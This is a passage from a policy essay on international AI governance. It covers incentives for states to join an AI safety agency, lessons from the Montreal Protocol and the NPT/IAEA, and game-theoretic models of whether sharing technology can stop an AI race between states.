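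Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea matter because of their place in the chip supply chain. Dennis and colleagues point out that the United States has had to coordinate with all four to restrict the flow of chip technology to China. The four can refuse to sell to states outside an agreement and can report where chips go, which would help inspectors identify who could run a large training project. Without their help, a leading state would struggle to keep advanced chips from non-members, and an agency could no longer reserve its most valuable benefit for members.

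These states would mainly lose sales, and money can make up for that. Taiwan must also consider its security. Justen suggests that the United States could offer Taiwan more protection and financial benefits in exchange for secure supplies and tighter export controls. Justen is open to combining such traditional inducements with AI benefits, and for Taiwan the traditional ones would probably matter more. A United Nations agency might not be able to admit Taiwan, which is not a UN member, so the United States would have to make this deal itself.

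Other states have cheap electricity, land and a government that wants data centres. They can require cloud companies to identify their customers, report large training runs and turn away developers without a licence. A leading state would want this because its companies could otherwise avoid limits at home by renting computers abroad. These hosts have only modest leverage now, since the United States and China already have most of the computing power, but they would have more if the leading states tightened their own rules.

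The obvious reward for a host is more chips, but providing them would add to the capacity the agency wanted to inspect. Justen mentions hardware that would allow only training runs below a set size. *International Agreements on AI Safety* says that controls built into chips need further research, and that governments might have to replace or refit hardware already in use. For now, the agency would do better to offer hosts computing time in a centre it controls.

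Most states have no frontier developers, no important role in making chips and few large data centres. They can offer diplomatic support, which Dennis and colleagues list among the things leading states want. A rule that 150 governments have endorsed is harder for another government to dismiss. These states can also ban dangerous training now, before they have an industry that would object. A modest grant might be enough to recruit Malawi, which would give up very little by joining, but for the same reason its membership would add very little to anyone's safety.

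### Recruiting a coalition and securing a lead

Justen sees two reasons for the United States to make such payments. One is to recruit states into a coalition for safe AI development. Members would regulate their own developers and agree not to spread high-risk capabilities, and shared benefits would compensate them for the burden. Justen's precedent is the Marshall Plan, in which American money and technology helped Western Europe recover after the Second World War and strengthened alliances the United States wanted anyway.

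The other reason is to secure the American lead. If a rival is close behind, the developers in the lead may feel that they can't stop for safety tests. With a comfortable lead, they could slow down, evaluate their models and think about where to use them. The United States could therefore offer benefits to allies in return for protecting its supplies and tightening their export controls. It could also offer benefits to a rival developer to stop racing, but that deal would be harder to make and would have problems of its own.

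All this depends on the United States using its lead to work on safety. Justen concedes that it might not, because a national project focused mainly on winning could keep building new models faster than its safety researchers could deal with them. Justen also notes that if the companies keep the profits and the models, the government may have little to share beyond extra tax revenue.

The two aims also conflict. China has no reason to fund an agency that secures an American lead, and strong reason to undercut it. If China offered cheap models and data centres to the states that the United States was trying to recruit, those states would have a better alternative to joining, as with the rival supplier in the illustration, and each would cost more to recruit. An agreement that both leading states supported would avoid this bidding war, but it could hardly promise either of them a lead over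 the other.

### Whether benefits go where they buy the least restraint

States with the least to give up will join for the smallest benefits. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an agency has 12 units of benefits to distribute each year, and that a near-frontier state would join for 12 while a state with no AI industry would join for 2. The agency can recruit either one near-frontier state or six states with no AI industry. If its donors judge it by how many states join, it will recruit the six, and the training of dangerous models will continue much as before.

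Climate treaties have suffered from this. Barrett argues that a successful treaty must get countries to participate, get them to comply, and require them to cut emissions substantially, all at once. Managing one or two of these is easy. Nearly every country joined the United Nations climate convention and complied perfectly, because the convention did not oblige anyone to cut emissions.

The Kyoto Protocol required some countries to cut their emissions, and Barrett shows which countries joined. Russia's limit was its base-year level of emissions. In 2005, excluding land use and forestry, it was emitting 28.7% less than that, so it had spare permits to sell and joined. China and India joined without having to cut anything. The United States, which had a target 7% below its base-year level, was emitting 16.3% more than that level and did not join.

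There may still be a case for recruiting states early. A state with no AI industry today may have one in ten years, and it will find a ban on dangerous training easier to accept now than when a local company wants to do that training. But the participation condition must also hold in ten years, when the state will have more to lose from the rules and better prospects outside them. It may then ask for more benefits or leave. Even so, joining early would leave it with a law in place and some officials who know how to run an inspection.

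Paying the most to the states with the most to restrain could also encourage states to speed up their AI programmes, which Justen warns they might do to gain bargaining power. For example, a government would have a reason to open a large laboratory if it expected $1 billion for closing it. The agency could limit this by basing payments on what a state had before negotiations began, but late starters would reasonably call that unfair. Justen adds that selective sharing could upset states that think they have received too little.

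An agency would probably do best to keep two separate budgets. One would fund development grants, which donors could judge by results in clinics and schools, and the other would reward states that have something to restrain. The objection is a good one against a single fund meant for both purposes, but much weaker against an agency that knows the purpose of each payment.

### The Montreal Protocol

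The best-known test of such incentives outside the nuclear field is the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that deplete the ozone layer. Manufacturers used these chemicals in refrigerators, air conditioners and spray cans. The ozone layer protects everyone from ultraviolet light, including people in countries that keep making the chemicals, so states had a clear temptation to free ride. Even so, every member of the United Nations eventually joined.

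The treaty combined a punishment with a reward. It banned trade in the controlled chemicals between parties and non-parties. The reward came in June 1990, when representatives of sixty countries met in London to renegotiate the treaty and agreed to create a Multilateral Fund, according to Gallagher. Rich countries pay into the fund, and over several decades it has given poorer ones substantial support to acquire new chemicals and training to use them safely, according to Rabe (2026). Rich countries also had to transfer safe substitutes and related technology on fair terms.

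China and India were still outside the treaty at the time of the London meeting. Both had very large populations, and many of their people would soon want refrigerators. If the two countries had stayed out, they could have undone much of what the rich countries achieved. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

This timing suggests that the money mattered. The trade ban had been in the treaty since 1987 without bringing either country in, but both joined within two years of the promise of a fund. *The Montreal protocol must act to prevent global climate change* describes the fund as a response to developing countries that hesitated to ratify because of the cost. *Polluting the Protocol* (2024), a report by the campaign group Environmental Investigation Agency, also credits the fund with underpinning the treaty's success since 1991.

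But the trade ban was becoming more painful in the same years, because a country loses much more trade by staying out once most of the large producers and customers are parties. Mexico ratified in 1988, before the fund existed, so at least one large developing country didn't need the money as an incentive. Substitutes were also improving. Rabe writes that some firms, including major American ones, were already developing and patenting the next generation of chemicals. They saw a commercial advantage in a treaty that restricted trade in the old ones and subsidised the switch.

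In the participation condition, the fund raised *s*, the trade ban lowered *o* and the new chemicals lowered *c*. All three made joining more attractive at about the same time, so China's decision to join shows that they were enough together, but not how much each contributed.

Barrett gives the payments a limited role. He thinks they mainly replaced the problem of getting rich countries to cut their own emissions with the problem of getting them to pay poor countries to cut theirs. The rich countries did pay, but Barrett's wider argument implies that the money would have achieved much less without the trade ban. *International Agreements on AI Safety* cites research by Hoffman and colleagues that is consistent with this, finding that treaties are more effective when they concern trade or finance and contain enforcement mechanisms.

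An AI agreement could copy the ozone treaty's combination of rewards and a trade ban, though parts of it would work less well. Advanced chips are a bit like ozone-depleting chemicals in that they are physical goods from a small number of suppliers, so a ban on selling them to non-members could be painful if the chip-supplying states took part. But customs officers can't stop someone from downloading an open model. The lack of substitutes is a bigger problem. A refrigerator with a new coolant keeps food just as cold, but nobody can yet offer France a safe replacement for everything it hopes to gain from a frontier AI industry. States would therefore give up more by complying, and the agency would need larger rewards, a harsher trade ban or both.

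Barrett cautions that potent trade restrictions can lack credibility and legitimacy, so states might not believe the threat of a harsher ban. Companies would lobby against losing customers, and a poor country that lost its chip supply for refusing rules written in Washington and Beijing would win a lot of sympathy. Offering money would help even if it didn't directly persuade any state to join, because cutting off a country that has turned down a fair offer is easier to defend than cutting off one that could never have afforded to comply.

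## When sharing technology can stop a race

Computing credits would probably not persuade France to give up a frontier AI industry, and would be even less likely to persuade China. A country that close to the frontier would want some of the technology itself, and it would have to believe that the sharing would continue. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) describes a deal between two rivals in which the leader shares some of its discoveries and the laggard stops racing in return. The paper uses a mathematical model to work out when such a deal could hold with nobody to enforce it.

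The paper is a draft from July 2022, which the two researchers marked as preliminary and asked readers not to cite. GovAI's research list, *International institutions and agreements*, still gave that date in 2026. It labels the paper a journal article, but no journal version seems to have followed.

### How the model works

Two states are building up knowledge about AI, and one starts ahead. In every round, each state decides whether to pay 1 to do research. Research has a fixed chance of producing a discovery, so a state that is behind can catch up through luck. Research also has a fixed chance of causing an accident, which harms both states. At the end of the round, the leader can give the laggard any discoveries it lacks. Shared discoveries carry no accident risk, because the leader has already made the mistakes.

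If only one state has a discovery, it gains α from it in every later round. Once both have it, each gets α/2. Sharing a discovery therefore moves half its value from the leader to the laggard without increasing the total. The states gain jointly from a deal because they pay for one research programme instead of two and have fewer accidents.

At some point a discovery will amount to transformative AI, which here means a breakthrough big enough to change the strategic situation. Nobody knows how far off it is, and each advance at the frontier has the same chance of being that breakthrough. The race ends when one state gets there. In every later round, that state receives a reward and the other receives a penalty.

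Without a deal, the two states usually race. Either both continue until one wins, or the laggard drops out once it falls too far behind. Under the deal, the laggard does no research. Each time the leader makes a discovery, it hands over one older discovery, so the gap between them stays the same. The leader stops sharing only when it reaches transformative AI. If either state breaks the terms, both go back to racing permanently, a punishment game theorists call a grim trigger.

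The lagging state accepts that the other state will get transformative AI first, along with the disadvantages of coming second. In return, it gets a growing stock of useful technology without paying for the research, and it suffers fewer accidents.

### Why the gap can be too small or too large

Stafford and Trager find that if ordinary discoveries are worth little, a race is easiest to stop when one side is far ahead, because a laggard with almost no chance of winning will give up without being offered anything. This can also be true if accidents are very harmful, because the leader may share its technology with a laggard that is hopelessly far behind, just to stop it experimenting. Stafford and Trager call this the Hopeless Laggard effect.

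If ordinary discoveries are worth more, the laggard will do research even when it cannot win. In one of the paper's examples, a discovery is worth 0.9 a round to a state that has it alone, research succeeds 40% of the time, and payoffs lose 5% of their value with each round of delay. A laggard far behind loses 1 by doing a round of research and, on average, another 0.25 from the accidents it may cause. The 40% chance of gaining 0.45 a round for ever is worth about 3.4, which is more than the expected loss of 1.25, so the laggard does the research however wide the gap.

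A deal would suit this laggard, since it would receive discoveries at the same average rate without spending the 1.25. But the leader would break the deal. By holding back a single discovery, the leader keeps 0.45 a round that it would otherwise have given away, worth about 8.6 in all. The punishment is a race, which the leader has much less reason to fear because it is almost sure to win.

In this case the deal works only if the gap is exactly two discoveries. At a gap of one, the laggard has a good enough chance of winning that it prefers to race, and at three or more, the leader prefers to keep its discoveries. Stafford and Trager call this the Goldilocks effect. The number two has no practical meaning, since nobody can count the discoveries that separate OpenAI from DeepSeek. With other values in the model, the deal works over a wider range of gaps, or at no gap if ordinary discoveries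 are valuable enough.

Higher stakes can make a deal easier to reach. In the case above, losing the race lowers a state's payoff by 4 a round. If it lowered the payoff by only 1, the laggard would accept a deal whatever the gap, but the leader would never offer one because it would not be worried enough about losing.

*Geopolitical Frictions and Technology Transfers* (Camacho, Garfinkel and colleagues, 2025) provides some support for the upper limit from outside AI. In its model, leaders are also more likely to block transfers of dual-use technology when the gap is larger, and data on international patent flows and sanctions broadly support the theory. However, the working paper has not been peer reviewed, and selling a patent differs a good deal from giving a rival knowledge in exchange for restraint.

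### Deals when one side cannot see the other

So far each state can see everything the other does. Stafford and Trager also test two versions in which one of them cannot.

In the first version of the model, the laggard can do research in secret while still receiving the leader's discoveries. It can't openly use much of what it finds, and an accident would reveal the secret research. For some parameter values the laggard gains by cheating, and a leader that expects this never offers a deal. But the laggard stays honest, even though nobody can check, when transformative AI is a long way off or when accidents are likely or damaging, because a small chance of winning then doesn't justify the secret research.

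In the second version, the laggard cannot see whether the leader has discovered anything, so the leader hands over one discovery at fixed intervals. The deal can last, but bad luck can also end it. If a run of failures lets the gap close, the leader has nothing to hand over, and the laggard cannot tell this from cheating.

These results show that a deal is possible without perfect monitoring, but not that one is likely, because nobody has measured the values for real AI research. In each version, only one state lacks information about the other. The United States and China would each worry about what the other was hiding, and the paper does not analyse that case.

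### Why knowledge can work where cash fails

If a leader paid the laggard to stop racing, the laggard would fall further behind every year. Once it could no longer race, the leader would have no reason to keep paying.

In an example with invented numbers, a laggard values its chance in the race at 9, and the leader offers it 2 a year to stay out. If the laggard will no longer be able to threaten to race after three years, the payments will stop then, so the laggard expects at most 6 and refuses. If the leader instead shares knowledge worth 2 a year, and this keeps the laggard close enough to return to the race, the leader has a reason to keep sharing. If each year's benefit counts for 0.9 times as much as the previous year's, receiving 2 a year forever is worth 2 / (1 − 0.9) = 20, and the laggard accepts.

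If the leader paid 10 at the start, the laggard could take the money and race anyway. Annual payments can fail from the first year, because the laggard would go back to racing shortly before they were due to end, so the leader would stop paying shortly before that, and so on back to the beginning. Stafford and Trager find that sharing knowledge works and cash does not when ordinary discoveries come quickly but transformative AI is far off. Quick discoveries let the laggard predict fairly well when it will have fallen too far behind.

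In other cases, cash works better than sharing technology. If discoveries are rare, the payments may last long enough to satisfy the laggard, and for some parameter values only cash works. Because a laggard paid in cash falls further behind each year, an unexpected event is also less likely to tempt it back into the race.

The argument poses a problem for hosted access, in which the leader lets the laggard use its technology without explaining how it works, for example through an online service. Stafford and Trager mention this option in a footnote but do not model it. It would presumably have the same effect as cash. A Chinese hospital would benefit from using an American model, but Chinese engineers would learn little about building one. The gap would widen, and the United States could eventually switch off the service without fearing a race.

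Two premises of the bargain therefore conflict when the recipient is a serious rival. The bargain is safe only if the benefits can be shared without spreading dangerous capability. In the model, however, the leader keeps sharing because the shared knowledge helps the laggard stay in contention for transformative AI. An agency that shared only crop forecasts and medical tools would pose less risk, but the laggard would lose the threat that made the leader keep its promise.

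The threat may also fade faster than the model allows. *The IAEA Solution* treats knowledge as a number that rises by one when the leader shares something. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) objects that one party can't simply hand knowledge to another, because knowledge consists of evidence and a way of reasoning from it. A laboratory that had done no frontier research for five years would have lost many of its best people, and American technical reports would not replace them.

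### When catching up makes a race more dangerous

In this model, research has a fixed accident rate, so the two states can reduce accidents only by doing less research, not by working more carefully. In other models, competitors can trade safety for speed, and in some of them, helping the competitor that is behind does harm.

The best-known early example is a model that Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman published in 2016. As *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) describes it, each competitor chooses a level of safety once, and more safety means slower work. The competitor with the highest score wins, and its safety level determines the chance of avoiding disaster. Each competitor has a reason to cut safety a little to get ahead, which encourages the others to do the same.

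*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe 2022), another preliminary draft, models a race that unfolds over time. Two states learn about a technology at a steady rate. In each round, a state can deploy the most powerful version it can build, deploy a weaker and safer one, or wait. A disaster gives both states a payoff of −1, winning gives 0, and losing gives −e, where e is between 0 and 1 and measures the enmity between them. The United Kingdom would not mind much if the United States won, so its e would be close to 0, while Russia's would be much higher.

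Whether catching up is dangerous depends largely on *e* multiplied by *p*, the chance that the weaker technology will end the race in a given round through victory or disaster. If *e* × *p* is very small, neither state deploys until it has mastered the technology, and there is no disaster. In a middle range, a laggard waits while behind, but both states deploy once it catches up, so catching up raises the risk. If *e* × *p* is large, the laggard gambles while still behind because it sees no better way to win. Catching up then lowers the risk because the laggard can get the same performance from a version it understands better.

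A laggard with little chance of winning may become more reckless as it catches up, while one that already has a fair chance and hates to lose may become more cautious. A donor would need to know which kind of rival it was helping. It would also need to know how far the help would bring the rival, because a state could become more reckless before it becomes more cautious.

Sharing safety research has a similar problem. In one example with low enmity, both states always deploy their most powerful version if its risk of disaster is below about 17%, and neither deploys it if the risk is above about 20%. Research that cut the risk from 21% to 16% could therefore make a disaster more likely overall, because both states would then deploy a version they had been avoiding. When enmity is high, states are more likely to be using the dangerous version already, so safety research is more likely to help.

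Information about rivals' progress can also make a race safer or more dangerous. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, find that states that learn they are far apart compete less, while those that learn they are close cut safety drastically to win. Inspections that helped hold a deal together could therefore do harm if the deal collapsed, because both sides would know how close the race was.

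### What decides between the two results

The two drafts share two authors and look contradictory at first, but they make different assumptions.

| | Stafford and Trager on sharing | Stafford and colleagues on deployment |
|---|---|---|
| What the laggard gives for knowledge | It stops its research | Nothing, because there are no deals |
| What happens to the gap | A deal holds it constant | It can close as the laggard learns |
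| Choice between safety and speed | None | Each state chooses how risky a version to deploy |
| Punishment for breaking a promise | A permanent return to racing | None |
| Effect of higher stakes or enmity | Can make a deal possible | Can raise the risk, never lowers it |

The first two rows matter most. Under the sharing deal, the laggard stops racing and receives old discoveries at the rate the leader makes new ones, so it never catches up. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, the danger comes from a laggard that gains ground and is still free to deploy. Sharing knowledge could therefore reduce risk if the recipient accepts real restraint in return, but increase it if the recipient keeps racing.

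This makes the order of events important. If the leader shares first and hopes for restraint later, it may help the laggard through the stage at which the laggard takes more risk. It would be safer to start with a small exchange and share more as inspectors gain confidence. If the deal broke down, the laggard would also be closer to the leader than if the leader had shared nothing, which is a reason to withhold the newest discoveries even from a partner that has behaved well.

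### The assumptions in 2026

Stafford and Trager let a state's research include work by its private companies, as long as the state has better access to that work than its rival does, for example because it controls exports. But stopping a company from selling abroad is easier than making it give its discoveries to a competitor. An American president who promised China a year-old training method would first have to get it from OpenAI or Google, which would expect compensation or go to court.

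Domestic companies would also keep racing one another. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) reports that races in its exercises could arise between companies alone, especially when governments did not restrain them and ignored the risks. In the sharing model, only one state does research once the laggard stops. In 2026, several American companies would still be doing research, each of which could cause an accident, so a foreign rival's withdrawal would reduce the risk of an accident less than it does in the model.

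Companies might restrain themselves even without sharing technology. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that would both lose their profits in a disaster. If the risk is low, they race. At intermediate risk, they may race or slow to the pace of safety research, depending on what each expects of the other. At high risk, racing all the way is no longer an equilibrium. In the cooperative outcome, the leader may pause while the follower catches up, and the two then advance together. A closer contest is safer in this model because both firms share the risk and see each other's progress. But if safety research starts too far behind, the leader keeps racing.

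Fudenberg and Koh also examine what happens when firms hide new models for a while before releasing them. At intermediate risk, restraint may last only if the delay is short, since a long delay lets a firm that cheats build a large lead before anyone responds. This weakens the claim in *The IAEA Solution* that a leader can hardly hide discoveries if it wants to profit from them. An AI company can profit from an unreleased model by using it to build the next one.

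A more serious limitation is that the sharing model has only two players. Suppose the United States shares discoveries with France and France stops its frontier research. The United States still has to beat China, so France's restraint no longer guarantees an American victory and is worth less to the United States. China could also offer France whatever the United States held back. Stafford and colleagues added a third competitor to their deployment model, and their main results held. They suspect, though, that more competitors would make evenly matched rivals less patient, because each would have less chance of winning with a safe technology.

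Open models cause a further problem, because they give laggards some of the leader's knowledge without a deal. Stafford and Trager suggest that a leader could hand over all its research up to a certain date. If open models are about four months behind, as Epoch AI estimated, a deal that released everything more than a year old might offer a rival little. To offer more, the leader would have to share recent work, which is the most dangerous to share. It could still offer training methods and failed experiments, which published weights do not reveal.

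Knowledge has an advantage over cash only when ordinary discoveries are frequent, as they are now, and transformative AI is far off. Fast progress makes the first condition more likely and the second less likely. In the worked case above, each discovery has a 10% chance of being the transformative one, so a leader researching alone takes 25 rounds on average to reach it. If the chance were 50%, the leader would take five rounds on average. The laggard would then receive few discoveries before losing for good, and might well prefer to race. A government that thinks transformative AI is two years away has little reason to accept a deal whose benefits arrive over twenty years.

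Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, adds that an agreement can weaken even while everyone keeps it. Gan models a leader and a follower that both pause frontier development while their stocks of chips continue to grow. With more chips, a state that cheats can catch up sooner, which leaves the other less time to respond. In the main example, a follower six months behind would need 12 months to catch the halted leader if it started cheating when the pause began, but only 5.74 months if it started two years later. After 18.9 months, the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs more than cooperation is worth. These figures come from an invented scenario and are not forecasts.

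Gan's example does help show what a leader should share with a rival. If the follower had as much computing power as the leader, it would catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. The leader should therefore not share chips with a close rival, although sharing them with a country that isn't one, such as Kenya, may be fine. Safety research looks much better to share, because cooperation would last 25.5 months instead of 18.9 if both countries verifiably did more of it during the pause. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, safety research can backfire, but there both states are free to deploy whatever it makes safer. The leader should therefore share more of it once both sides have stopped and inspectors can confirm this.

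### Which states the model covers

The sharing model fits a state that could plausibly reach transformative AI and wants something the leader controls. China is the clearest example, but it may be too close to the leader to accept such a deal. A government that believes it is months behind, with strong companies and most of the chips outside the United States, is unlikely to accept permanent second place in return for last year's discoveries. A deal in which China led and the United States gave up is at least as hard to imagine. For these two countries, a mutual pause of the kind Gan studies seems more realistic than a deal in which one of them concedes the race.

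France, Canada and the United Arab Emirates are further behind but still in the race. They might accept a sharing deal more readily, or even welcome one. But the United States might not keep it, since it worries much less about losing to any of them than about losing to China. It would have a stronger reason to keep the deal if it feared an accident in a French laboratory, because in the model a leader can go on sharing with a state far behind it when accidents are harmful enough.

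The chip-supplying states have a different kind of leverage. The Netherlands can threaten to sell its chipmaking machines to someone else, no matter how far behind Dutch AI developers fall. A leader might therefore continue cash payments to the Netherlands for longer than to a rival laboratory, but the model does not include a supply chain, so we cannot use it to estimate how long.

In the model, a leader has no reason to make a deal with most states. Malawi, for example, cannot threaten to win the race or cause an accident with frontier AI, so a leader would lose nothing by not sharing with it. Donors could still share benefits with Malawi for other reasons.

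Stafford and Trager suggest that an institution like the IAEA could arrange sharing deals and help punish states that broke them, citing the NPT as a historical example. But an agency with 150 members would find it hard to offer each one the right amount of technology, which in the model depends on how far behind the state is and how much it would gain by racing. France and South Korea would need different offers, and both offers would have to change as the technology changed.

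## What the nuclear bargain offered and whether it won members

Under the NPT, every state that gave up nuclear weapons got the same promise of access to peaceful nuclear technology, and about 190 states have joined. Stafford and Trager think the promise seems to have been an important factor in persuading countries like Egypt and Ukraine. If they are right, the NPT is an encouraging precedent for an AI agency. But states can join a treaty for reasons unrelated to what it promises them, so the number of members alone is weak evidence that the promise persuaded them.

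### From the Baruch Plan to Atoms for Peace

Governments tried to combine nuclear control with shared benefits a decade before the IAEA existed. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, recount that many people in 1945 expected atomic energy to bring cheap electricity and new medicines as well as a ruinous arms race, so a simple ban had little appeal. In November 1945, Vannevar Bush, who ran American wartime research, proposed a staged plan. Scientists everywhere would first get access to basic research. UN inspectors would then start work while states gradually exchanged more practical knowledge. Finally, the United States would convert its bombs to peaceful uses.

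The Acheson–Lilienthal Report of March 1946 went much further. Its consultants, including the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, doubted that inspections would be enough. They wanted a UN authority to own the world's uranium mines and refineries and to run every activity that could contribute to a bomb. States could still build power stations, which the authority would supply with "denatured" fuel meant to be unusable in weapons. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that denaturing of this kind is technically impossible, so it could not have solved the problem of separating peaceful from military uses.

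Bernard Baruch, the financier who represented the United States on the UN's atomic energy commission, presented a tougher version in June 1946. He wanted to abolish the Security Council veto on atomic matters so that the Soviet Union could not block the punishment of a violator. He also wanted to begin with a survey of Soviet resources, which would have required the Soviets to reveal secrets while the United States still had its bombs and could back out. Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, replied with a plan that reversed the order. States would ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months, the veto would stay, and each country's own laws would set the penalties. In December, ten commission members voted for the American plan. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which amounted to a veto.

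This episode is weak evidence about whether benefits can persuade a state to join. The two governments disagreed over who would disarm first and who could punish whom, and hardly at all over electricity. Zaidi and Dafoe think the plan had several causes of failure, each sufficient on its own, and that by the middle of 1946 the Americans were negotiating only for propaganda. The Soviet Union also had an excellent alternative to joining in its own bomb programme, which produced a successful test in August 1949 and was worth more to it than a share of future power stations.

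By the time President Eisenhower gave his "Atoms for Peace" speech to the UN General Assembly in December 1953, Britain had tested a bomb too, and the United States no longer had a monopoly to trade away. Eisenhower asked for much less than Baruch had, since no state would have to disarm or hand over its mines. The nuclear powers would contribute some uranium and other fissile material from their stockpiles to a new international agency. The agency would store the material safely and have experts work on using it for farming, medicine and electricity in places short of power. Eisenhower hoped the contributions would gradually reduce the stockpiles, but the nuclear powers would decide how much to give.

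### What the Statute and the treaty say

In October 1956, states adopted the Statute of the IAEA, which gives the agency its dual mission. Under the Statute, a government that wants help with a reactor must accept safeguards. It promises not to use the help for military ends and lets inspectors see the records and the site. If it breaks the promise and does not correct the breach, the Board of Governors, the agency's executive body, can suspend the help and call for the return of materials and equipment. This is a fairly pure form of conditional access. But the conditions cover only the project and any other activities for which the state asks for safeguards. In 1960, a country could accept an inspected reactor from the IAEA and build a bomb elsewhere with its own uranium without breaking its project agreement.

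The NPT closed that gap for its members by extending safeguards to everything nuclear in the country. It also promised them peaceful nuclear technology, a provision the superpowers had not originally planned to include. By the end of 1966 the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed on a treaty to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. Non-aligned countries and the superpowers' own allies objected that it would permanently divide the world into states that were allowed nuclear weapons and states that were not. Several objectors were the countries the superpowers most wanted to bind, because American intelligence had judged in 1958 that they could build a bomb within ten years. The superpowers began revising the draft in the second half of 1967 and added guarantees on peaceful nuclear energy. The General Assembly approved the final version in June 1968.

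The *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, published in full by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), defines a nuclear-weapon state as any country that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. That definition covers the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China.

| Article | Nuclear-weapon states | All other members |
|---|---|---|
| I | Must not give nuclear weapons to anyone, or help a state without them to get them | No duty |
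| II | No duty | Must not receive, make or seek help in making nuclear weapons |
| III | Must not supply nuclear material or specialised equipment to a state without weapons unless the material is under safeguards | The same, and must accept IAEA safeguards on all nuclear material in peaceful use |
| IV | Have a right to peaceful nuclear energy, must facilitate exchange and, if able, must help other members develop it | The same right and duties, so long as they respect Article II |
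| VI | Must negotiate in good faith on ending the arms race and on disarmament | The same |

These promises differ greatly in precision. An inspector can find that a state has broken Article II, but a breach of Article IV is hard to prove because the article calls for the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information without naming an amount, date or supplier. Article VI has no deadline either. The states without weapons therefore accepted a definite obligation in exchange for two promises to make an effort.

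The Non-Proliferation Treaty is most specific about a benefit that never materialised. In the 1960s some engineers hoped to dig canals and harbours with nuclear explosions, and Article V promised members without nuclear weapons the benefits of such explosions at a low price that excluded research and development costs. Negotiators working on an AI agreement might make the same mistake if they wrote today's most exciting application into the text.

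Article III also lets members sell reactors and fuel to a state that has not signed the treaty, provided that the material is under safeguards. A non-member could therefore buy an inspected reactor and leave the rest of its nuclear activities uninspected, while a member had to open all of them to inspection. The treaty left it to suppliers to limit these benefits to members.

### How technical cooperation works

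The IAEA calls its own assistance technical cooperation, and governments start the process. A health or agriculture ministry identifies a need, and the government submits an outline to the agency, which works with it on a full design. Projects run in two-year cycles, and the IAEA asked for outlines for 2028–2029 by 31 May 2026. Recipients want to keep control of this process. The G77, a bloc of developing countries, wants the agency to write the role of "the Government or Governments concerned" explicitly into future programmes (G77, 2025).

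The Board of Governors then considers the projects, usually in November. The Statute requires it to weigh whether a project is useful and feasible, whether the country has the staff and safety standards to carry it out, whether the country could have obtained the help elsewhere, and whether the agency is distributing its resources fairly. The agency delivers most of its help as training, visits by experts, fellowships and equipment.

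The IAEA funds its technical cooperation projects mainly through voluntary contributions. *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (2025) proposes a regular budget of €442.1 million for 2026, which members must pay according to a fixed scale. Of that, €171.4 million goes to nuclear verification, which includes the safeguards inspections, and €31.1 million to managing technical cooperation. The projects themselves depend on a separate fund, with a target of €98 million in voluntary contributions. With contributions from other sources, the agency expected to have €129.1 million for the technical cooperation programme in 2026.

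Members therefore have to pay for inspections but can choose whether to pay for most of the benefits. Even the inspection money is not secure. EEAS's *EU Statement on Agenda item 2*, from the European Union's diplomatic service, expresses strong concern that members still owed €124.2 million of their compulsory dues for 2025, nearly a third of the total. A government that falls two years behind on its dues can lose its vote, but it cannot lose its vote for giving nothing to the voluntary fund. Because most of the benefits depend on voluntary contributions, the agency would struggle to promise any particular country a steady flow of help for twenty years.

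Much of the programme has little to do with nuclear power. The largest areas of spending in 2025 were health and nutrition, food and agriculture, and safety and security, according to EEAS's *EU Statement on Agenda item 3* (2026). Kun.uz's *IAEA allocates €2.5 million to Uzbekistan for oncology staff capacity project* (2023) reports that the agency allocated €2.5 million to train staff for a national cancer centre Uzbekistan was setting up. If the agency divided the €129.1 million equally among its 180 members, each would get about €717,000 a year, so the Uzbek project was worth about three and a half years of one member's share.

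This help is useful, and it may matter more to a patient in Tashkent than anything else in the nuclear bargain. But it gave Uzbekistan no reason to sign the NPT, which the country had joined three decades earlier, in 1992. More importantly, a state qualifies for technical cooperation by belonging to the IAEA, not the NPT. India and Pakistan have never signed the treaty, but both have received assistance as IAEA members. The agency's Statute also forbids it to attach political or military conditions to its help, except those the Statute itself allows. Technical cooperation was therefore never a selective incentive, in Olson's sense, to join the treaty.

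### Reactor sales and the suppliers' conditions

Most nuclear technology went directly from suppliers to customers rather than through the international agency. Both sides preferred it that way, so the pool of fissile material that Eisenhower had proposed stayed small. Congress changed American law in 1954 to allow nuclear cooperation with other countries, and the United States soon signed agreements with dozens of governments and offered to pay part of the cost of their research reactors. The Soviet Union supplied Egypt's first research reactor, Britain sold Japan its first commercial power station, and Canada supplied a research reactor to India.

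Supplier states can still offer far more than the IAEA. Russia agreed to lend Egypt up to $25 billion for four power reactors at El Dabaa on the Mediterranean coast. The loan would fund the IAEA's whole technical cooperation programme for well over a century at its 2026 level. A deal of this size also brings decades of fuel, maintenance and training, which gives the supplier much more influence than aid such as a course for radiologists.

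In the treaty's first years, suppliers did not use this influence consistently. The historian Swango, in a 2014 work discussed by Stafford and Trager, argues that the United States had not committed to helping states that renounced weapons and was willing to share technology with some that stayed out. In 1975 West Germany agreed to sell Brazil up to eight power reactors and technology for enriching uranium and reprocessing spent fuel. Brazil did not join the NPT until 1998, so a state that had signed in 1968 could reasonably have questioned what it had gained by joining.

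India's nuclear test in May 1974 changed the suppliers' behaviour, because India had made the plutonium in a reactor supplied by Canada. The following year, seven supplier governments, including the United States and the Soviet Union, began meeting in London as what became known as the Nuclear Suppliers Group. In 1978 they published common guidelines, which listed the items that should trigger safeguards and called for restraint in selling enrichment and reprocessing plants. Canada and the United States also required new customers to put all their nuclear activities under inspection, a requirement the whole group adopted in 1992.

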